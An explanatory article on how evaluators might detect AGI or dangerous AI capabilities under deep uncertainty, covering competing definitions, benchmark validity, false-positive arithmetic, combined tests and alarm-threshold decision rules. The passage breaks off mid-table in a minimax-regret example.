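# Detecting advanced AI capabilities under deep uncertainty: criteria, false positives and verification

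## What it means to detect an advanced AI system

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. People disagree about the exact definition and about whether such a system already exists. A claim in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is AGI drew objections within days. Researchers also look for narrower capabilities, such as breaking into a computer network without human help. In both cases, detection means deciding from imperfect evidence whether a particular system has the capability. Most of the evidence comes from tests, and people usually have to act on it while doubts remain.

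### Alarms, misses and base rates

A household smoke alarm is a simpler case of the same problem. Its sensor responds to airborne particles, which both burning furniture and burnt toast produce. An alarm during a fire is correct, and an alarm set off by toast is a false positive. Silence during a fire is a missed detection, and silence when nothing is burning is correct.

Sensitivity is the share of real fires that set the alarm off. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless occasions that set it off. The base rate is the probability of a fire before the alarm is heard. Suppose particles reach the sensor on 1,000 occasions and 10 of these are fires, a base rate of 1%. The alarm detects 9 of the 10 fires, so its sensitivity is 90%. It also sounds on 99 of the 990 harmless occasions, a false-positive rate of 10%. Of the 108 alarms the household hears, only 9, or about 8%, are for real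 fires. Most alarms are false even though the device is fairly good, because fires are rare.

The maker could increase the sensor's sensitivity to catch the tenth fire, but the alarm would also go off more often over toast. With a given sensor, reducing misses increases false positives, and reducing both requires a better sensor. The same definitions apply to AI, with "systems that have the capability" in place of "fires".

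### How evaluators test a model

The systems of most interest are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Evaluators often start with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. One example is ARC-AGI, which the computer scientist François Chollet released in 2019. The model sees examples of coloured squares on a grid and has to complete a new pattern in the same way.

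A language model by itself only produces text, so testers put it inside a harness, the software that feeds it observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. Elicitation is the wider effort to bring out what the model can do, through prompting, tools, extra training and computing budget. Budgets vary widely. In early 2025, Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* put the cost of running OpenAI's o3 model on ARC-AGI at about $30 per task in an efficient mode and up to about $3,000 in a less efficient one. A score therefore reflects the model, harness and budget together, and changing the harness or budget can change what testers conclude about the same model.

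### Why AGI is harder to detect than smoke

AGI has no agreed definition, and small differences in wording can matter a great deal. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), cites a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers. Those asked when "all occupations are fully automatable" gave an aggregate forecast of a 50% chance within 121 years. Those asked when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers gave a 50% chance within 44 years. Part of the gap may come from question order, as readers of the essay pointed out, because the first group had already answered questions about a series of single occupations. Even so, anyone who writes a detection criterion (the statement of what observations would count as the capability being present) should expect two similar phrasings to lead to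 different verdicts.

No system has been confirmed as an AGI, so nobody can measure a test's sensitivity, the share of real AGIs it would flag. The false-positive rate is slightly easier to estimate, because testers can run the test on older models that everyone agrees fall short. But the systems most likely to be wrongly flagged are recent, strong models whose status is disputed. Tests for narrower capabilities are easier to calibrate. For example, if a system has broken into a realistic test network without help, evaluators can use it as a confirmed positive case.

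AI capabilities are also uneven. Moravec's paradox, first described in 1988, is that tasks people find easy are often hard for machines, and vice versa. More recently, Science News described models that answered PhD-level science questions but miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". Newer models may well count correctly, but testers still can't assume that a model that succeeds on hard tasks will succeed on easy ones, as they roughly could with a person. An average score can hide this unevenness, and the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo complained to Science News that many developers publish only a single accuracy figure for each benchmark.

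Finally, developers release new frontier models every few months and change the tools around them between releases. Even if a negative result is correct for the version tested, it may be out of date by the time evaluators publish it.

### Deep uncertainty

Decision researchers use the term "deep uncertainty" for problems of this kind. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, what the probabilities are, or how to value the outcomes. The DMDU Society, the field's professional association, uses much the same definition and adds that such decisions often unfold over time, in interaction with the system. Later work traces the idea to Lempert, Popper and Bankes's *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a 2003 RAND book on long-term policy.

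A fair die has known probabilities. Nobody can predict a roll, but everyone accepts the odds and the reason for them. Experts lack this agreement when they try to detect AGI. They disagree about how a benchmark score relates to performance on work that the benchmark leaves out. They also disagree about the base rate. One may start with a 1% chance that a given system is AGI and another with 50%. If the test had the smoke alarm's sensitivity and false-positive rate, a positive result would leave the first expert at about 8% and the second at 90%, even though both had calculated correctly. Finally, they disagree about how bad a needless halt in development would be compared with the release of a dangerous system. Further testing can narrow the first two disagreements, but it can't determine how to weigh the harms.

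Lempert and colleagues respond by examining a vast range of plausible futures and looking for near-term strategies, often adaptive ones, that perform well across them, rather than the best plan under one forecast. For a detection procedure, this suggests an alarm rule whose results both of those experts could tolerate, with a date for revising it. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, also warns that relying on predictions in such conditions can undermine trust and hinder good decisions. A single official probability that a system is AGI would be open to that objection.

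### Who needs a detection, and for what

The value people place on each outcome depends on what they will do with the answer. A developer may have a safety policy that requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of ability. For the developer's safety team, a missed detection could put a dangerous model into use without those safeguards, while a false positive costs delay and money. That is a reason to sound the alarm early, at a test result somewhat below the level that causes the worry. (The sales department may see it differently.)

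When a regulator finds that an AI system is advanced, the finding binds companies that can challenge it in court. The regulator therefore needs a false-positive rate that it can defend in public and a criterion that outsiders can apply. The definition it chooses also determines which systems a rule covers. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, said that a regulation to fit every definition of AGI was "simply impossible".

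Forecasters settling a question such as "will AGI exist by 2030?" have less at stake. An error in either direction is about equally bad for them, and they can often wait for more evidence. Waiting is harder for the parties to a contract that ties payments or rights to the arrival of AGI. One side gains if AGI is declared and the other if it is not, so each has a motive to contest the result. They probably need a demanding standard of proof and a judge both sides have named in advance.

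States are in the hardest position. Missing a rival's advanced system may expose a government to strategic surprise, while a false alarm may start a race or a confrontation over a system that does not exist. The government may also have to judge without being able to test the system at all. No single detection threshold can suit all these users. The same test result might reasonably lead a developer to add safeguards the next day but leave a contract unchanged for a year.

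### Will there be a clear signal?

All of this matters more if AGI will arrive without a clear signal, as Yudkowsky argued in 2017. He began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted to the smoke or reported it. In later variations, a student alone responded 75% of the time, and a student beside two actors who feigned indifference responded 10% of the time. Yudkowsky's interpretation is that people hold back because they fear looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it creates common knowledge. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so leaving is no longer embarrassing. He wrote that there will be signs of AGI, like the smoke, but never an alarm, because people will be able to dispute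 every sign until the end.

Yudkowsky bases part of his case on historical examples. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he helped to achieve it. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky selected these examples, and he grants that other people who said "fifty years" were right. The examples show that a leading expert can be badly wrong shortly before a breakthrough, but not how often this happens.

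His point about milestones is more relevant to detection. People are unsure how much intelligence a task requires, so the first impressive tasks that machines master tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers learned a little about progress in AI and rather more about chess, which narrow techniques turned out to be enough to win. Any milestone may similarly show that the task needed less intelligence than people had thought. Yudkowsky thought this explanation applied less to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, because its methods were more general, but he had to study the program's design to reach that view because a test score alone would not have shown how general its methods were.

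Grace (2021), a researcher at the forecasting project AI Impacts, agreed with about half of the essay but rejected its account of fire alarms. She observed that real alarms do not reliably get people to act. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm was ringing too, and the person surrounded by actors still stayed put. She suspected that people leave buildings largely because an authority expects them to, or because the alarm has woken them up. More importantly, societies have acted on other dangers without any such alarm. Concern about the ozone layer started with small groups of worried people, grew with the evidence, and led to national bans on the responsible chemicals after a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences.

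Her evidence about literal alarms is thin, mostly videos, social media posts and her own recollections. The ozone case is stronger, but it involved a definite chemical hypothesis that a panel of scientists could assess, and AGI offers nothing so definite. One reader commented on the LessWrong copy of her essay, *Beyond fire alarms*, that alarms may be rare and that this is the problem, because nothing then establishes common knowledge.

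The two sides disagree less about what to do than the argument suggests. Grace points out that people build fire alarms. They decide in advance what will set the alarm off and what everyone must do when it sounds. People can commit in the same way to acting on a chosen trigger, and then respond to it without having to admit they are afraid. Even if there is no clear natural signal of AGI, developers and governments can agree on an artificial one.

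*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a way to choose early warning signs, which it calls "canaries" after the birds that warned miners of bad air. Experts first list the milestones that lie on the way to some event. They then draw a graph in which an arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows further progress on B. Finally, they pick out the milestones that many arrows lead from and those that cannot be bypassed. A sensible refinement is to ask machine-learning researchers about the limits of the methods they use every day, since milestones towards human-level AI lie outside their expertise.

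As a trial, the two researchers took interviews with 25 experts about what held machine learning back from the level of an average adult on economically relevant tasks, and drew the graph themselves. It gave them three candidate canaries:

- abstract representations that keep the separate features of an input apart and let a system attach symbols to them;
- flexible memory, which a system can store, retrieve and revise as it learns;
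- the ability to reason about things that it cannot observe directly, such as another agent's intentions.

They say the map is far from definitive. They would also set a low bar for what counts as a canary, because they think it is worse to miss a real one and lose the chance to prepare than to waste some money watching a few false ones.

The main advantage of such a list is that experts make it in advance. Once they have named a sign in public, they will find it harder to explain the sign away when it appears, and others can check whether the predicted advances followed. But Yudkowsky's point about milestones also applies to canaries, because a system might pass a test of flexible memory through a shortcut that leads to no other advances. "Flexible memory" also needs its own criterion and pass mark before anyone can say that a system has it. Cremer and Whittlestone also acknowledge that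 publishing a map of milestones might speed up the progress it was meant to monitor, and that a canary is useful only if some time passes between the warning and the event. The method also assumes that somebody has already decided which event to watch for.

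## Writing a criterion for a target no one has agreed on

Anyone who writes a criterion for AGI first has to decide what to count, and that choice can determine whether a system qualifies. Some people count the jobs a system could do, while others count its scores on psychological tests, how fast it learns, or the votes of experts. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) applies a selection of prominent definitions to the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under a definition based on task performance. It did not hold under definitions based on levels of capability, psychological tests or learning, and the economic definition was inconclusive without data on how much human labour the systems had replaced. One person chose the definitions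 and did all the scoring, so the individual verdicts are open to dispute. But the definitions measure different things, so more evidence about the systems would not necessarily make the verdicts agree.

### Paid work and levels of performance

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is easy to explain to a government or an investor because it concerns work people pay for. It doesn't specify whether "most" refers to occupations, working hours or wages.

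A profit test can produce false positives. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly treated AGI as a system that can earn $100 billion in profit, but Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Definition of AGI* that the iPhone also earns billions. Employment figures can miss a capable system, because employers may take years to adopt one that could already do the work. An evaluator who uses the wording of OpenAI's charter therefore needs trials on samples of real work. OpenAI itself has not kept to that wording. *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses "generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes new company principles that put less weight on AGI.

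*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), from Google DeepMind, replaces the single threshold with a scale. It rates a system on performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it can do). According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, an "emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person, the next three levels start at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a "superhuman" level comes after those. AlphaGo counts as a narrow system at the 99th-percentile level. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) notes that the AI systems of about 2024 reached only "emerging AGI" on this scale.

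Morris and colleagues rate what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it, so slow adoption does not lower the rating. They do not supply a fixed list of tasks, so the result depends heavily on who picks them. Using only tasks with ready-made tests may produce a false positive, because it leaves out awkward work that nobody has turned into a test. If every kind of task is included, a few weak results can keep the rating low, and the evaluator may miss a system that is expert at almost everything. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the generality scale has only two values, narrow and general. They propose five, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

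### Cognitive profiles and learning speed

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by human abilities instead of jobs, as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well ...". They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from over a century of test results. Their list has ten domains, each worth 10 points, and a system needs all 100 points to count as AGI. They scored two OpenAI models this way.

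| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Developers have released much stronger models since, so the totals are mainly useful for showing how the method works. The zeros for memory storage matter more. A system with full marks everywhere else and no ability to retain what it learned would score 90, and Hendrycks and colleagues admit that a kind of amnesia would severely limit it. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that anyone could call such a system generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) attributes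 this problem to the arithmetic mean, which lets strength in one domain make up for having none in another. If evaluators took the weakest domain as the score, both models would get zero. Publishing the whole profile beside the total, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, seems the minimum evaluators should do.

Their threshold of 100 can also miss real general intelligence. They describe a score of 100 as mastery across all the tested dimensions, well beyond what a college degree implies. A deaf person would lose most of the points for auditory processing, but nobody would conclude that they lacked general intelligence.

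Another Google DeepMind team, which includes Morris, has dropped the total score. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists ten faculties, including attention, learning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and social cognition. The team proposes giving the same tasks to the AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then reporting the percentage of people the system beats on each faculty. A score below the human median on any faculty would indicate a significant weakness. The team has not yet scored any real system and concedes that good tests are scarce for the four faculties named here.

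François Chollet, whose ARC-AGI puzzles appeared in the previous section, measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns tasks that are new to it, rather than by how well it performs. The ARC Prize Foundation uses the puzzles to test this. Chollet argues that a developer with enough training data can get a high score on almost any known task, so the score may reflect the data more than the system. False positives arise when the tasks stop being new, for instance after a developer has generated thousands of practice puzzles in the same format. Missed detections are also likely, because a system that learned slowly but already knew how to do nearly every office job would fail Chollet's criterion while meeting OpenAI's.

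### Lists of achievements, question rules and votes

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published in December 2024, sets out a bet based on a list of ten tasks instead of an abstract definition. The bet is between Gary Marcus, a scientist known for his scepticism about generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. If AI systems can do eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000.

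Four of the tasks are within reach of ordinary adults:

- follow the plot of a new film
- answer questions about a new novel
- write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts
- learn a new video game within minutes or hours

Two of the tasks need professional skill: writing legal briefs without invented cases and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The remaining four are writing Pulitzer-level books, writing Oscar-level screenplays, making Nobel-level discoveries, and translating mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

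A system that did all six of the easier tasks would still need to do two of the hardest four. Very few people could do even one of those, and a reader of the bet objected that the books, screenplays and discoveries would show substantially more than AGI. The list is therefore more likely to miss an AGI than to flag something that falls short. Heavy tailoring to each task could still produce a false positive, so the bet rules out ten completely separate systems and lets the judges decide how general a successful system is. Marcus also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* with 32 others, so he has endorsed two criteria that could classify the same machine differently.

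Forecasting sites need rules that a stranger can apply years later. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) is among the best-known such questions, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces its rules for a prediction market. One unified system must do all of the following:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges ask difficult questions and try to unmask it as a machine
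- assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, given suitable robotic hardware
- average 90% on a broad set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject
- solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises these rules as both too strict and too loose. Robotics lags behind other abilities, so the rules could miss a system that can do remote office work but fails the model car task. They also don't test the ability to carry out long projects, so a system could pass and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Another weakness is that the question can close without a demonstration if the developer states confidently and credibly that its system could meet the criteria. The minimum of 75% per subject is also missing from Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, a March 2026 copy of the Metaculus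 page, so a system with one very weak subject could pass under that version and fail under the other.

A panel vote can settle cases that written criteria leave open. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked whether more than half of its expert panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Under the panel's strict definition, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree by then and, if it does, a median date of 2050. In the March 2026 copy, the Metaculus crowd expected a "general AI system", as defined by Metaculus's own criteria, in September 2032. Some of the 18-year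 gap must come from the difference in criteria, though the two groups also contain different people, and 80,000 Hours thinks Metaculus attracts forecasters who are unusually interested in AI.

Requiring "every" occupation means that a single occupation that is hard to automate could delay the verdict for years. "Commercially available" excludes a system that a company keeps for its own use, which may be the kind a government most wants to detect. The panel could also produce a false positive, because its members read the same announcements and see the same benchmark scores, so a majority could make the same mistake.

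### Whether a test measures what its name promises

All these criteria depend on construct validity, which means that a test measures the ability it is named for. Even a carefully designed test can lack it, as the Winograd Schema Challenge did. The challenge consists of sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a reader has to work out that "it" is the trophy. People do this with ordinary knowledge about objects and sizes, and the designers expected that a machine would need common sense too. Language models then solved the challenge. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) concludes that it was a mistake to treat commonsense knowledge and reasoning as prerequisites for the task. The scoring was clear throughout, so an objective pass mark is not enough to make a test valid.

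Tests made for people can mislead when given to machines, because psychologists established what those tests measure by studying human beings, who have roughly similar brains and limited time to prepare. A person who does well on a vocabulary test will probably also reason fairly well, so the test gives some information about abilities it does not cover. The same links may not hold in a machine that has read a large part of the internet. Human categories of ability may also fit AI systems badly. Burnell and colleagues expect some aspects of human cognition to be irrelevant to AI systems, and they mention abilities that people lack, such as perceiving the world through laser ranging.

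Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the web, a test of its memory for historical events ends up measuring its ability to search. Hendrycks and colleagues call such substitutions "capability contortions". Their main example is a model that cannot store new memories and instead keeps a huge amount of text in its context window while it works.

A workaround is arguably as good as the real thing if the work gets done, and Burnell and colleagues, like Morris and colleagues, deliberately judge what a system achieves and ignore how. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that long inputs take a lot of computation and fail on jobs that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Evaluators can test this claim about performance by setting a job that lasts three weeks and checking whether the system still applies a correction it received on the second day. If it does, the lack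 of long-term memory matters much less for a criterion about work, though it may still matter for one that claims to compare minds.

### Combining tests

No single test covers general intelligence, so most criteria combine several, and the rule for combining them can matter as much as the tests. Suppose evaluators have three tests for the same capability. Each has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and their errors are independent, so a wrong result on one test doesn't make a wrong result on another more or less likely.

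If a system must pass all three tests, a capable system passes about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and a system without the capability passes about 0.01% of the time (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05). If one pass is enough, a capable system is missed only when it fails all three tests, which happens one time in a thousand, but about 14% of incapable systems also pass. The last column below gives the chance that a flagged system has the capability when the base rate is 1%.

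| Rule | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Flagged systems that are real, at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 90% | 5% | 15% |
| All three | 73% | 0.01% | 98% |
| Any one of three | 99.9% | 14% | 7% |
| At least two of three | 97% | 0.7% | 58% |

Requiring a pass on two out of three tests gives fewer false positives and fewer false negatives than a single test, so this type of rule is a good choice when neither error matters much more than the other. The Marcus–Brundage bet uses the same type of rule, requiring eight out of ten. Metaculus requires all four of its tests. When a rule requires every test, a real AGI is more likely to fail as the list grows. If a criterion required a pass in ten separate faculties and each test had 90% sensitivity, a real AGI would pass all ten only about 35% of the time. Raising that to 95% would require a sensitivity of about 99.5% on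 each test.

The good figures in the table assume that the tests' errors are independent, but tests of AI systems often share a flaw. For example, all three sets of questions might have leaked into the training data. Suppose such leaks let 4% of incapable systems pass all three tests, while the other 96% pass each test by luck about 1% of the time. Each test still has a false-positive rate of about 5%, so checking the tests one by one would not reveal the problem. But the rule that requires passing all three now has a false-positive rate of about 4%, some 320 times the rate for independent tests. At a base rate of 1%, only about 16% of flagged systems would have the capability, roughly the same as with one test.

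Misses can also be correlated. If a faulty harness makes 8% of capable systems fail all three tests, even the lenient rule misses at least 8% of them, compared with 0.1% if misses were independent. Adding a fourth test in the same harness would hardly help. Varying the source of the questions, the format, the harness and the team that runs the test is better. Trial runs on older, weaker models can also show whether the same models falsely pass more than one test.

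### One line or several

Given these difficulties, some researchers would give up on a single threshold for AGI. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) makes a similar case about research goals. For detection, the strongest reason is that the capabilities people fear need not arrive together with AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues list several that could come earlier or later, including an AI that can create pandemic pathogens, one that can run cyber campaigns against power grids, and one that can carry out AI research without human input. A safety team that waited to decide whether a system was AGI might act too late on all of these. Each is also easier to define than AGI, and a dispute about one need not delay a decision on another.

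Some documents need a single answer to whether a system counts as AGI. The parties to a contract may need to know whether a payment is due, and a forecasting question has to be resolved. Aguilera Briones argues that nobody can apply a contract or regulation that depends on AGI until someone defines the term, although research on dangerous behaviour can continue without the label.

Both sides can have most of what they want if developers and regulators base safeguards on specific capabilities, and people who need a single threshold define one for their own document. A profit-sharing contract could reasonably use an economic criterion, but that criterion would be a poor basis for a law on dangerous research. Problems arise when someone reaches a verdict under one criterion and applies it under another because both use the term "AGI".

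### What to put in writing

Suppose a draft criterion is "The system can do the work of an accountant." Two careful evaluators could test the same product and disagree, because the criterion leaves out most of what they need to judge whether the product meets it.

The criterion has to identify the system being tested. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole product, including its built-in tools, because outsiders often cannot separate the model from the rest. The result then depends on both the model and the harness, so the criterion should name the version of each. It should also state whether the system may call on other models and how much tailoring to accounting is acceptable.

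The criterion needs to list the permitted tools. If the system has a spreadsheet, a tax database and web access, the accountants in the comparison group should have them too.

A criterion needs to specify how often the system must succeed. Metaculus accepts a single demonstration for the model car, which shows that the system can succeed but not that it usually does. Generative systems can give very different results when they repeat a task. If a system gets each step right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it will complete 20 steps without error only about 36% of the time. An employer would want to know how often the accounts are right, and how bad the errors are when they aren't.

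Whether a system meets a criterion can depend on the cost limit. Marcus and Brundage suggest a limit of about $1 million in computing and ten person-weeks per task, which is generous for a scientific discovery but far too high for a tax return. The Forecasting Research Institute's limit of five times the human cost would exclude a system that spent $1 million on a job an accountant does for $2,000.

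The human comparison group must also be specific. The median qualified accountant is a much harder standard than the median adult, who may never have prepared a balance sheet. The comparison groups in the criteria above range from adults with a secondary education to the top tenth of each profession, and many systems could meet the lowest standard but not the highest.

Finally, the document must name the judges and say who may change the criterion later. Marcus and Brundage leave the decision to a panel that both must accept, and the panel may take months and consult anyone it likes. Hendrycks and colleagues let anyone grade a system from their task descriptions, so the same model can receive different AGI scores. Aguilera Briones would also record who wrote the definition and who profits from a particular answer. Outsiders have reason to distrust even a sound criterion if the developer who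 wrote it can revise it after seeing the results.

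## Setting the alarm threshold, and acting when the answer is unclear

Evaluators with a written criterion still have to choose an alarm threshold, the test result at which they will raise an alarm. The best threshold depends on how common the capability is and how harmful each kind of error would be, and experts disagree about both.

### Two overlapping groups of scores

Engineers developed signal detection theory in the early 1950s for problems such as radar, where an operator has to decide whether a faint blip is an aircraft. In their 1966 book *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, the psychologists David Green and John Swets explained how to use it to study perception. In a typical experiment, a listener hears noise on every trial, sometimes with a faint tone in it, and says yes or no to whether there was a tone. Two people with equally good hearing may answer differently, because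 one says yes at the slightest suspicion and the other only when sure. The theory lets researchers measure how well people hear separately from how readily they say yes.

The same idea applies to tests of AI models. Suppose models without a certain capability score 40 points on average and models with it score 70. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two-thirds of them fall within 10 points of the average. The curves overlap, so a model that scores 57 could belong to either group. Discriminability, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, which is 3 here. If it were zero, evaluators could not use the score to tell whether a model has the capability.

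Evaluators can put the alarm threshold anywhere on the scale, with these results:

| Alarm threshold | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 98% | 16% |
| 55 points | 93% | 7% |
| 60 points | 84% | 2% |
| 65 points | 69% | 0.6% |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a test's sensitivity against its false-positive rate at every possible threshold. Changing the threshold only moves the test to another point on the same curve, so evaluators need a test with a higher d′ to reduce both kinds of error. Averaging scores from repeated tests can help if much of the variation comes from chance. Using tasks closer to the capability in question can also help.

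Without a confirmed AGI to supply the higher group of scores, evaluators can draw this curve only for narrower capabilities, and then only roughly.

### When an alarm is worth raising

Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% (a d′ of about 2.9), and the base rate is 2%. Of 10,000 systems like the one being tested, 200 have the capability. The test flags 180 of these, along with 490 of the other 9,800, so about 27% of the 670 flagged systems have the capability.

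A second test with the same error rates would again flag 162 of the 180 capable systems but only about 25 of the 490 others, provided its errors are independent of the first test's. About 87% of the systems flagged by both tests would then have the capability. If the two tests share a flaw, such as leaked questions, the second result adds much less information.

Whether 27% is high enough for an alarm depends on how much would be lost from a miss and from a false alarm. Let q be the probability, after the test, that the system has the capability. The expected loss from staying silent is q times the loss from a miss, and the expected loss from raising an alarm is (1 − q) times the loss from a false alarm. Raising the alarm is therefore the better choice when the odds that the capability is present, q ÷ (1 − q), exceed the loss from a false alarm divided by the loss from a miss.

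Bayes' rule links these odds to the test result. The odds after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is if the capability is present than if it is absent. Substituting this and rearranging gives the rule for raising an alarm:

likelihood ratio > (odds of absence before the test) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

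The rule counts only the extra loss from a wrong decision, so it excludes the burden of safeguards that turn out to be necessary.

With a base rate of 2%, the odds against the capability being present are 98 to 2, or 49 to 1. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, an alarm requires a likelihood ratio of at least 4.9. A positive result on the test above has a likelihood ratio of 18 (90% ÷ 5%), so one positive is enough. If the two errors were equally bad, the required ratio would be 49, and evaluators would need a second independent positive.

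If a miss is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, the required likelihood ratio falls to 0.49. A ratio below 1 is evidence against the capability, so the developer should have safeguards in place before anyone runs a test and remove them only after a fairly reassuring result. A negative on the same test, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.11 (10% ÷ 95%), would be reassuring enough if the test really has a sensitivity of 90%.

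The rule also gives an alarm threshold on the 100-point test, where a score of exactly 55 has a likelihood ratio of 1, a score of 60 about 4.5 and a score of 65 about 20. A required likelihood ratio of 4.9 puts the threshold at about 60 points, and a required ratio of 0.49 puts it at about 53.

### Why the answer is unstable

The calculation is reliable only if its inputs are accurate, and small changes in the base rate can reverse the decision. The table below uses the same test, with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate.

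| Base rate | Probability after one positive | After two independent positives | Required likelihood ratio, miss 10 times as costly | Required likelihood ratio, miss 100 times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8% | 62% | 19.9 | 1.99 |
| 1% | 15% | 77% | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 2% | 27% | 87% | 4.9 | 0.49 |
| 5% | 49% | 94% | 1.9 | 0.19 |
| 10% | 67% | 97% | 0.9 | 0.09 |

Suppose two experts agree that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. The first puts the base rate at 0.5% and would not raise an alarm even after a positive result, because the result's likelihood ratio of 18 is below the 19.9 required. The second puts the base rate at 10% and would raise an alarm before the test, then withdraw it if the result was negative. If a miss is a hundred times as bad, the first would raise an alarm only after a positive result, and the second would keep the alarm on even after a negative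 one. In both cases, the test can change only one expert's decision.

The losses are at least as uncertain. A company can estimate the sales it would lose from a month's delay, but nobody has comparable figures for a catastrophe that has never happened. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the company's estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) scenarios as highly uncertain, for lack of historical data.

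Developers rarely publish the figures they use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the safety policies of 12 AI companies against standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm it will accept. Many policies use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company may have more precise figures internally. But outsiders can't check whether an alarm threshold is reasonable unless they know what risk it is supposed to limit.

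### Deciding without agreed probabilities

Evaluators can set a threshold without estimating the base rate by fixing the false-positive rate in advance and accepting whatever sensitivity results. In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that, for any chosen false-positive rate, an alarm based on the likelihood ratio gives the highest possible sensitivity. On the 100-point test, a false-positive rate of 1% requires a threshold of about 63 points and gives a sensitivity of 75%. A safety team might prefer to fix the miss rate instead, for example by setting the threshold at about 47 points to catch 99% of capable models and accepting a false-positive rate of 25%.

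This approach suits a regulator who must defend an error rate in court. Choosing 1% over 10% still requires a judgement about how harmful false alarms are compared with missed capabilities. The approach also needs more data than evaluators usually have. If they try the test on 20 older models that lack the capability and none sets off the alarm, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

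Minimax regret uses costs but no probabilities. An option's regret is its cost minus the cost of the best option in the same circumstances. The decision-maker finds each option's largest possible regret and picks the option with the smallest one. Suppose a developer has three options and assigns them the following costs, in arbitrary units.

| Option | Cost if capability absent | Cost if capability present | Largest regret |
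|---|---|---|---|
| Release normally | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| Release with safeguards | 4 | 20 | 10 |
| Hold the release | 15 | 10 | 15 |

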